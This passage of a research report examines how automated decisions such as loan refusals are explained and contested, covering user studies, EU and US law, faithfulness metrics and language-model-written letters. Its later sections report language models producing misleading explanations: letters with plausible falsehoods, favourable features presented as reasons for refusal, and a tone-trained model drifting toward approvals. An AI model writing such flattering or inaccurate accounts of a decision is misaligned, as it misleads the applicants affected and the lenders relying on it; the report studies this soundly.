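When models disagree about an applicant, a bank has options besides reversing the decision or ignoring the disagreement. It could adjust the models until they nearly agree, using a procedure that *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests. It could also combine the models and have the system give no decision when they conflict, which reduced arbitrary predictions in the medical setting of *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). For a loan, the bank would then pass the case to a person, who could ask the applicant for more information.

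Reviewing the decision seems the most reasonable response when models disagree, because disagreement shows that the decision was close but is only weak evidence that it was wrong. Ignoring the disagreement would probably be unpopular. In a survey for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), members of the public strongly opposed relying on a single model when other good ones exist, and also opposed settling the matter at random. Another possible reason to act is that such disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups, according to work cited in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026).

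An applicant could not check this herself. The lender would train the models and report how many agreed, and it could make the disagreement look small by choosing models that closely resemble its own. Freiesleben and colleagues say the models should be a random sample of the plausible ones, but they also say their account works best when both sides want an accurate decision. They leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict.

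### Access to evidence in legal disputes

Past cases give a rough idea of how much evidence helps people contest a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the 120 that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%).

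Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access causes success. One researcher did all the coding, and a case counted as having partial access if the people bringing it could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to manage that. A settlement also had to be worth at least $50,000 to count as a success, so we can learn little from the figures about a dispute over a €20,000 loan.

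### What people accused by a system wanted

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked people what they would want if they had to object to a decision, whereas the researchers discussed so far asked what evidence ought to change one. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, about a system that Amsterdam designed but never deployed. When somebody reported an address, the system would have estimated the probability that the owner was letting it illegally to tourists, and officials would have decided whether to investigate.

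Each participant read a made-up letter from their own city. It said the housing department had found that their home was illegally rented, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet with an imitation SHAP list, which included "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list did not explain this in a way they could use. One, who was familiar with basic statistics, said, "Don't give me these numbers." The participants wanted to know what they had done wrong. A street code may explain why a model flagged an owner, but it is not evidence that anyone broke a rule, and she cannot dispute it the way she could a claim that tourists stayed in her flat on a certain weekend.

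What people wanted to contest depended on their situation. Those who imagined having a licence expected to settle the matter by showing it. Some who imagined that they had never let the property began to question the system itself, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen. The loan applicant has the same difficulty proving that she never missed a payment.

People at every level of AI knowledge wanted to contest whether the decision was correct, whether the city could lawfully use AI, whether the underlying policy was appropriate, and whether there was any real proof. Those with more knowledge also raised bias, discrimination and privacy. In general, only people with experience of AI fairness thought they could use the weights in the explanation to build an objection, and only two of the 21 people worked in that area.

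Yurrita and colleagues group the participants' needs under three themes:

- **Help in making sense of the decision.** They wanted short, plain information about their own case, with details available if they asked, and a way to discuss it with an official. Some would also have consulted a lawyer or an AI expert.
- **Support in objecting.** They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could deal with unclear cases. Many wanted an independent third party as well, and some wanted to join with others who had received the same letter.
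- **Someone responsible.** They did not think it was their job to correct the system's mistakes. One wanted employees to challenge its output before sending a letter, and another held the city responsible even if it had paid a company to build the system.

Joining with others might work better for finding errors than for checking explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that a group of applicants may be far too small to test whether a lender's explanations are accurate. But even a few owners could notice that the city had overlooked all of their licences.

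The participants all had university degrees, and none had received such a letter in real life. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although some objected to the system only after reading the sheet. An accusation of illegal letting also differs from a loan refusal because it concerns whether something happened. Yurrita and colleagues caution against assuming that their findings apply beyond the enforcement of public rules.

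### A conversation or an advocate

Someone who knows her own life well may still not know which part of it matters to a decision. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who can't think of a possible cause until the doctor asks the right question. They cite Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for service jobs after personality tests. He knew he had bipolar disorder, and earlier job reports showed it had not affected his work, but he may not have realised it was relevant to the tests.

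They therefore support Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the law, the model and earlier disputes. A case worker could have told Behm to ask how the tests affected his applications. She could also help people use a limited number of queries well and explain what the answers mean.

A conversation can also give the lender information that it lacks. In a letter, the lender states what is on the applicant's file without checking with her whether it is true. An employee who asked, "Did you miss a payment in March?" might discover the error in a minute, before the applicant had learned anything about the model. For the conversation to change the decision, the employee would need the power to correct the file and run the application again.

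If she only wants to correct a simple factual error, help from a bank employee may be enough. If she wants to argue that the bank should have considered her savings, or that its model discriminates, she needs help from someone whose job does not depend on defending the decision. One participant in the housing interviews asked for "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". Such help costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund groups of affected people, provided the groups stay independent of the organisation making the decisions.

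## What the law says a recipient must be told

The law in the European Union and the United States requires lenders to explain a refusal. How much they must explain depends on where the applicant lives and often on whether she asks.

### Which outputs carry a duty to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

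The husky photograph falls outside these rules because it contains no information about a person. A film review's author may be identifiable, but labelling her review "positive" normally changes nothing in her life. The developer of either classifier may need an explanation to do his job, but these rules don't entitle him to one.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, lists "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and recruitment in Annex III. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of the systems listed there. An employer who ran a sentiment model over staff emails to decide on promotions would be using it for a listed purpose, even if the same model had previously sorted film reviews.

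The right to an explanation doesn't always depend on how much is at stake. Software that finds tumours in scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it under Annex I. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it may not give the patient a right to an explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had run an automated check and found her not creditworthy enough.

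*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, reports that the Austrian data protection authority then ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK still received nothing more, because the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision thought the company had already told her enough.

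The company had given her a score that showed very good credit, and had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet she had been refused because of an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The explanation was short and readable, but it apparently didn't describe that assessment. She could suspect this only because the score contradicted the refusal.

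A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

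The last item would have let CK test whether the stated rule matched the company's treatment of other people.

### "Actually applied"

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on February 27, 2025 that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court reasoned mainly that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

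Before the Court's ruling, scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. According to *The explanation dialogues*, the words appear only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding introduction. The Court found the right in Article 15, which is binding.

It also ruled that a company can't comply by just handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain.

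The Court added that the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but not every counterfactual would be enough, because the Court also required that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the invented lender told its applicant only that she needed to earn €33,000, she wouldn't know that it had also considered a missed payment.

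A list of SHAP values, by contrast, includes all four features, but she can't learn from the −8 for her address that another 18 months there would have been enough. The lender could meet both requirements in a few lines by listing the four facts on her file and, beside each, the value that would have brought her to 20 points.

If the missed payment isn't hers, the rights to see and correct her data may help her more, and they don't require anyone to explain the model. The Court pointed out that the opening words of Article 15(1) let people see their personal data and check that it is correct. She can then ask the lender to correct any errors under Article 16.

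### Secrets, and who gets to check them

The Court ruled that if a company believes a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

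*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary by consumer law scholars, welcomes the ruling as a first step but notes that consumers still can't demand the weights directly. The Court didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum either. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. The Court requires the company to describe what it actually did, but CK must rely on an authority or court to check whether that description is true.

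Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also saw no alternative to an outside auditor for complicated models. But few people would litigate over a small loan for as long as CK did. She won her first court decision in 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what that decision entitled her to.

The Court had already dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 7, 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA declined to reveal its weights and argued that the bank had made the decision. A bank in that position can reply that it only followed the score, which leaves the applicant with nobody to ask. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In that case, the bureau must give the applicant an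 explanation.

If a loan officer really weighs the case and treats the score as one of several factors, the GDPR right is much less certain. Two newer laws apply more broadly.

### Credit decisions with a person involved

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, has applied since November 20, 2026. Its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee approves the computer's result.

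The applicant can demand human intervention. This entitles her to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also entitles her to give her point of view and to ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

This is close to what the homeowners interviewed by Yurrita and colleagues wanted, although it doesn't guarantee that the review will change anything.

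The reference to "risks" is unusual. A lender would presumably have to tell an applicant what could go wrong with an automated assessment, for example that its records may contain errors or that its model scores her partly on how other borrowers behaved. Neither SHAP nor a counterfactual provides this information.

The Directive also requires a lender that refuses credit based on a database search to tell the consumer the result, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. An applicant with somebody else's missed payment on her file would then at least know which database to check for the error. Because this is a directive, she has to rely on the national law that implements it, and the details may differ between countries.

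### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article's text. The right applies only if the decision has a significant effect that the person *considers* harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

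Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025) that they would have the right to an explanation from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. It is unclear whether the amendment in effect postponed that right too.

The amended Article 113 keeps August 2, 2026 as the general starting date. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to the systems in Annex III from December 2, 2027. The Council of the European Union (2026) gives the same account in the amendment's introduction. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so on this reading, people have had the right since August.

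One objection is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. This isn't decisive, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can already consult.

The other objection, based on the amended Article 111(2), is harder to answer. For high-risk systems put on the market or into service before the postponed rules start on December 2, 2027, the Act applies to operators "only if" the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. Every credit model now in use belongs to this group, and the date is still a year away. Taken literally, this means no lender owes anyone an explanation under Article 86 before then, and a lender that leaves its old model unchanged might not owe one afterward either.

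Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this exemption as covering only the postponed requirements, which could allow Article 86 to apply now. But the Act's text refers to "this Regulation", so the literal reading, that the exemption covers the whole Act, seems stronger. Article 86 has formally started to apply, but someone refused today would be unwise to depend on it until a court settles the matter. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, August 2, 2030, which matters to people refused a benefit.

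Even without the delay, Article 86 would add little for most loan applicants, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR for this reason. The delay is worse for job applicants. If a recruiter makes the final choice from a list that software has ranked, the GDPR may not entitle a rejected candidate to an explanation, and the credit directive doesn't apply.

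BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively. However, the article's wording is less demanding than the Court's in CK's case. A deployer could describe the main elements of a decision without telling the person how different data would have changed it.

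### What an American lender must write

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. The lender does this in the adverse action notice described at the start. The duty is the same whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

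Under the federal rule, a lender can't just tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give the principal reasons for the rejection, and they must describe factors it actually considered. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender scores applications, it must disclose a factor that was a principal reason even if the applicant can't see how that factor relates to repaying a loan.

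The hypothetical lender would therefore have to mention the applicant's address if it was a principal reason for its decision. But it wouldn't have to justify using the address or explain how it counted against her. For example, the commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary also suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. For a model that adds up points for each factor, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP. Lenders were using this comparison long before SHAP existed.

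Suppose that, on average, the people who barely qualified for a loan from the invented lender earn €33,000, have missed 0.6 payments, asked to borrow €16,000 and have lived at their address for two and a half years. Their average score is 21 points.

| Feature | Her points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people barely approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | +30 | −10 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −9 | −6 |
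| Years at current address | +12 | −8 | +7 |
| Amount requested | −10 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Total | 17 | −29.5 | −4 |

If the lender compares her with a typical applicant, the letter would give income as the main reason, followed by missed payments and her address. If it compares her with people who barely got a loan, missed payments would come first and her address would drop off the list, because she has lived there longer than most of them. American law lets the lender choose either list. The second is more useful to her because it shows why she fell short of approval.

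If the refusal relied on a credit report, another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender can't choose the closest reason on the sample form if the real one is different or more specific. The Bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in one notice in May 2025, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the rule, not the circulars.

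Colorado's 2024 law on AI went beyond credit to cover "consequential decisions" in fields such as employment, housing and insurance. As first passed, it required a statement of the main reasons for an adverse decision, including how far the AI system contributed to it. It also gave the person a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, to appeal to a human. Legislators later postponed and amended the law, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

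### What legal specialists make of the standard methods

These laws describe what a person should learn but don't specify which method a lender should use. *The explanation dialogues* therefore tested standard explanations of an automated credit decision on people who work on AI and law. The explanations included SHAP values and contrastive examples, which describe similar applicants who got a different result. Nine specialists completed a questionnaire, and the researchers carried out six interviews.

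The specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The specialists' views on whether an explanation complied were closely connected to how well it would help a person exercise her rights. There were only nine specialists, and the researchers chose them deliberately, so their views can't be taken to represent the legal profession. But if specialists struggled with the explanations, an ordinary loan applicant would probably struggle more.

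Earlier guidance from European data protection authorities, which the study describes, recommends telling people what categories of data went into a profile, why those data are relevant, how the organisation built the profile and how it used it in the decision. A SHAP list covers some of this, but not why the data are relevant. One weakness of the guidance is its example of a refused loan, in which the lender explains that scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions", a statement any bank could make to any applicant.

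Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, took a different approach and scored ten methods against the AI Act. They interpreted Article 86 as requiring an explanation that names only features that influenced the output, leaves out none that did, stays stable when the input barely changes, and is short. Resistance to deliberate manipulation counted for half as much as stability. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on every property, turned the ratings into fractions of 5, and averaged three groups of properties. Applied to their ratings, the formula gives these results for four of the methods:

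| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP came first and LIME last among the methods suited to explaining single decisions. The order of the leading methods didn't change when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 20%.

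The researchers warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance, and there is reason for some caution about the ratings too. ChatGPT drafted them from the researchers' guidelines, though the researchers checked the drafts against the literature and changed every one. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation is hard to reconcile with Bordt and colleagues' finding that changing the comparison group can move most of an attribution from one feature to another. DiCE loses most of its marks because it can give different counterfactuals each time it runs, which Wachter and colleagues would count partly as an advantage.

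No recipients took part in the scoring, so the scores don't conflict with what the legal specialists reported. SHAP can describe a model accurately and still produce a list that a lawyer finds hard to use. The scoring also has no category for whether a person could contest the decision, which is what the Court wanted to make possible in CK's case. A lender that chose SHAP for its score would still have to turn the numbers into something the applicant could act on.

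### The recipient's state of mind

The GDPR requires explanations to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, particularly when the reader is a child. It makes no similar provision for a reader who is frightened or upset. Sovrano and colleagues note that legal explanations need not be fully personalised and may address an "average" customer. A letter can therefore comply even if the applicant is too distressed to follow it.

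The other provisions on explanation don't mention distress either. The consumer credit directive comes closest by requiring lenders to refer refused applicants to debt advice where relevant. That could help someone worried about money, but it doesn't affect how the lender explains the refusal.

The AI Act treats emotion as something that machines detect, and lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses in Annex III. If a lender adopted Schütze and colleagues' proposed system and watched an applicant's face for signs of trouble, it would face additional duties once the postponed rules apply.

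Some rules may help an upset reader by accident, such as those that require a written notice or give her somebody to question. American lenders often send their reasons with the refusal, when the news is fresh, whereas in Europe the applicant usually has to request the full explanation. Having to ask gives her time to recover, but the explanation is little use if she is too discouraged to request it. Under any of these laws, a lender could send the reasons with the refusal and offer to go through them again a week later.

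## How the usefulness of an explanation is measured

A lender can obey all of these laws and still not know whether its letters help anyone. Researchers who study classifiers mostly measure how faithful an explanation is to the model, and whether it helps readers predict the model's output or correct its mistakes. Researchers who study people receiving decisions mostly ask them to rate fairness, understanding and satisfaction. They less often check whether people who act on an explanation get a different decision, or whether those who object succeed.

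An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose again that the missed payment on the loan applicant's file belongs to somebody else, and that the invented lender is choosing between three letters:

| Letter | Accurate about the model | States a change that would work | Lets her find the false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of SHAP values | Yes | No | Yes |
| "We would lend you €14,000" | Yes | Yes | No |
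| "We declined because you did not meet our criteria" | Yes, trivially | No | No |

Asking her how satisfied she is would not fill in any of these columns.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Even faithfulness is not a single measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests apply to highlighted words:

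sufficiency = score of the full text − score of the highlighted words alone (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score of the text without them (higher is better)

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that "dull and badly acted" is a negative review, and 94% when its input is only "dull" or only "badly acted". If an explanation highlights "dull", the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness both give 0.01. That score is nearly perfect for sufficiency, because the word alone almost accounts for the output, but nearly the worst possible for comprehensiveness, because deleting the word barely changes the output.

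Shanklin and colleagues do not think either test is wrong. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but a highlighted word is too ambiguous to check. It might mean that the word is enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on it. The right test depends on what the reader will use the explanation for.

They apply this to a method that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing the reasons given in credit refusals. The method uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved profile, and names the factors with the largest shares. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons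 names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, but the letter gives her no reason to check it.

The bank could instead rank factors by how much the score would fall if each one alone changed. But this fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would seem to have any effect.

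### A true reason that does not help

Under the rules for public benefits, any one of several facts is often enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

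Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it gives as reasons would get the request approved, while everything else stays the same:

valid if there is a y with D(y) = approval, where y differs from x only in the facts in Δ

Here x is the facts about the person, D is the set of rules, and Δ is the facts the explanation gives as reasons, except those that define the request. Changing the request does not count as recourse, so advising the loan applicant to borrow less might not qualify.

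In this framework, a reason is a set of facts that together guarantee refusal, whatever else is true, and would not do so if any one of them were left out. The family was refused for two reasons, its assets and its home, and has to remove both for a new application to succeed. An explanation is valid only if it names at least one changeable fact from every reason. Naming a single reason is enough only when it shares a changeable fact with each of the others. For example, if one exemption covered both the assets and the home, the lack of that exemption would be part of both reasons, and a family told about it could deal with both at once.

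This makes it possible to predict from the rules alone when a true reason will fail. Arunkumar V did so for seven rule systems, four that control access to computing resources such as documents and code, and three that decide on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons, no single one was enough. In the exception, which is based on the code-hosting site GitHub, the reasons share a fact about the person's role.

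The invented lender's point system is more flexible, because extra income can make up for a missed payment. But a lender can combine points with fixed rules. Suppose this one also rejected everyone who had been in their job for less than a year, and the applicant had just started hers. She could follow its advice to borrow €6,000 less, reach 20 points, and still be rejected again.

### What twenty models wrote

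Arunkumar V then tested 20 language models on 420 refusals, half with several reasons and half with one. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Together, the models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. Another model picked out the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked them against the rules. The author labelled 200 of the explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's 95% of the time.

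The study mainly tested whether checking that an explanation is correct would reveal that it does not help. It measured the chance that a helpful explanation scores higher on the check than an unhelpful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For refusals with one reason, checking whether the small models had named a true reason scored 0.93. For refusals with several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave a true reason in full, 37% would still have left the person refused.

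A language model is useful as a judge only if it is asked the right question. Three models in the study gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on the same measure, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An agency could therefore use a model as a checker, but it would first have to test it against the rules.

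Stronger models wrote valid explanations much more often. The ranges below are for refusals with several reasons:

| Models | Valid with ordinary instructions | Valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller open models | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| Larger open models | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% | 96–99% |

The best models have nearly solved the ordinary case, but they still do less well when a person has four or more separate reasons against them. The commercial models averaged 84% on those cases.

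Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised Gemma-3-12B's share of valid explanations from 23% to 84%. More surprisingly, asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Presumably they still gave only one reason, phrased as advice. When the same models received a complete list of reasons computed from the rules, 95% of their explanations were valid on average. An agency that already runs its rules as a program should probably compute this list and use the language model only for the wording.

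Recourse validity is a generous test because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it names would reverse the decision, even if it never mentions that change. When the models wrote to the person affected, between 37% and 95% of their explanations were valid, depending on the model, but the specific changes they suggested would have reversed the decision in only 8% to 56% of cases. An explanation could also pass by listing every fact on the form, so the study separately measured how many of the named facts were relevant.

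Sometimes nothing a person could change would reverse the decision. In the housing rules, 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons rest on something the family cannot change, such as certain past convictions. That figure is a share of possible combinations of facts, not of real families. People in this position may most need to know that reapplying is pointless, but the study did not test whether the models' explanations include this.

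The test also doesn't check whether the facts on file are correct. If the file wrongly lists somebody else's home as the family's, an explanation can be valid and still leave the family to deal with a rule that should never have applied to it. But naming every reason helps here too, because a family told only about its assets will not learn that the authority thinks it owns a home.

### Explanations that satisfy without informing

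Other explanations satisfy people without giving them any information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let somebody go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the person said "because I have to make copies".

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether people trust software more when it gives placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no information. Thirty participants used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who in the scenario disliked salad. Those who saw placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," trusted the app about as much as those who saw real explanations,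 and generally more than those who saw none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four out of ten in each of the other groups. Ten people per group is too few for a firm conclusion, but the placebic explanations seem to have affected what people chose as well as how much they trusted the app.

A larger experiment measured what people learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 participants choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice case, a placebic explanation might state that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits. An informative one would add that this person had a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. Participants then took a test without help:

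| Explanations during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

Participants did clearly better with informative explanations than with placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, informative explanations significantly increased the bonus money participants earned but did not significantly reduce the size of the error (p = .073). Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the program that gave them, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

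Participants who did better on the test were also more satisfied with their practice, so their satisfaction ratings partly reflected their own success. Similarly, if someone has just been turned down for a loan, her rating of the letter explaining the decision may partly reflect the refusal.

Empty or misleading explanations can reduce people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs were winners, and fewer of them followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people in an image classification task underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Someone looking at a picture can spot a poor explanation more easily than a loan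 applicant can.

Langer's team thought that people accept empty reasons when little is at stake but pay more attention when the stakes are higher. A loan refusal is a serious matter, and the older research on employees found that an inadequate explanation can make a decision seem less fair than no explanation would. So a letter that gives an empty reason may fail with the people who most needed the money, though nobody seems to have tested this.

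### Refusals in an encouraging tone

Language models can make a letter sound considerate at almost no cost. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a small model to decide mortgage applications and write to the applicants in a "polite, encouraging tone". The last stage of training rewarded messages for being readable at an eighth-grade level and for containing polite expressions such as "thank you". The researchers then asked 110 online participants to compare its messages with those of the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's message in 78% of comparisons, and their ratings rose on every scale:

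| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.45 |
| Actionability | 3.44 | 4.05 |
| Fairness | 4.18 | 4.55 |

The ratings do not measure whether the suggested steps would have led to approval, and the participants were not the applicants. The trained model also made more accurate decisions, so its tone may not explain all of the improvement.

The training in tone may even have affected the decisions, although Cheng and colleagues meant it not to. When the model wrote to applicants, accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.0% to 82.5%. But lenders had approved about three quarters of the applications, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how the model handled those they had refused. Judging from the precision and recall figures, the model approved about 31% of the refused applications before this training and about 61% after it. There was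 no such shift when the model wrote to loan officers. Training a model to encourage people may therefore make it less likely to refuse them, which is a serious fault if the same model both decides and explains.

The 2025 paper *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports a more general version of this problem. Its instructions for rewriting answers more warmly required the factual content to stay the same.

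Fluent letters can also be wrong about the decision. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into letters explaining 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education. Every model's letters used more positive words than negative ones on average. The two smallest models presented more than half of the features that had counted in a person's favour as reasons for the unfavourable decision, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 3%. Two models told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods.

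Well-meant additions can also take up space in an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes assured rejected law school applicants that race and gender had played no role, including 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Letters were limited to 250 words, and those with the assurance mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's less important features, compared with 23.6% in letters without it.

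A kind tone in a letter can help the reader take in the reasons for a decision, but it can also make her less likely to question them. A lender could test which happens by sending warm and plain versions of the same letter to people whose files contain a known error. If fewer people who get the warm version notice the error and object, the warmth is discouraging objections, however satisfied those people are. Counting complaints alone would not settle this, because a clearer letter might also reduce complaints that come from misunderstandings.

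### Models in place of human raters

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers want to use language models as stand-ins. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier experiments with people. They compared the models' rankings of the conditions with people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average over all models and tasks was 0.65. Task averages ranged from 0.51 for recourse to 0.76 for explanations of film recommendations. Three of the tasks had only three conditions, so a random order would match perfectly one time in six.

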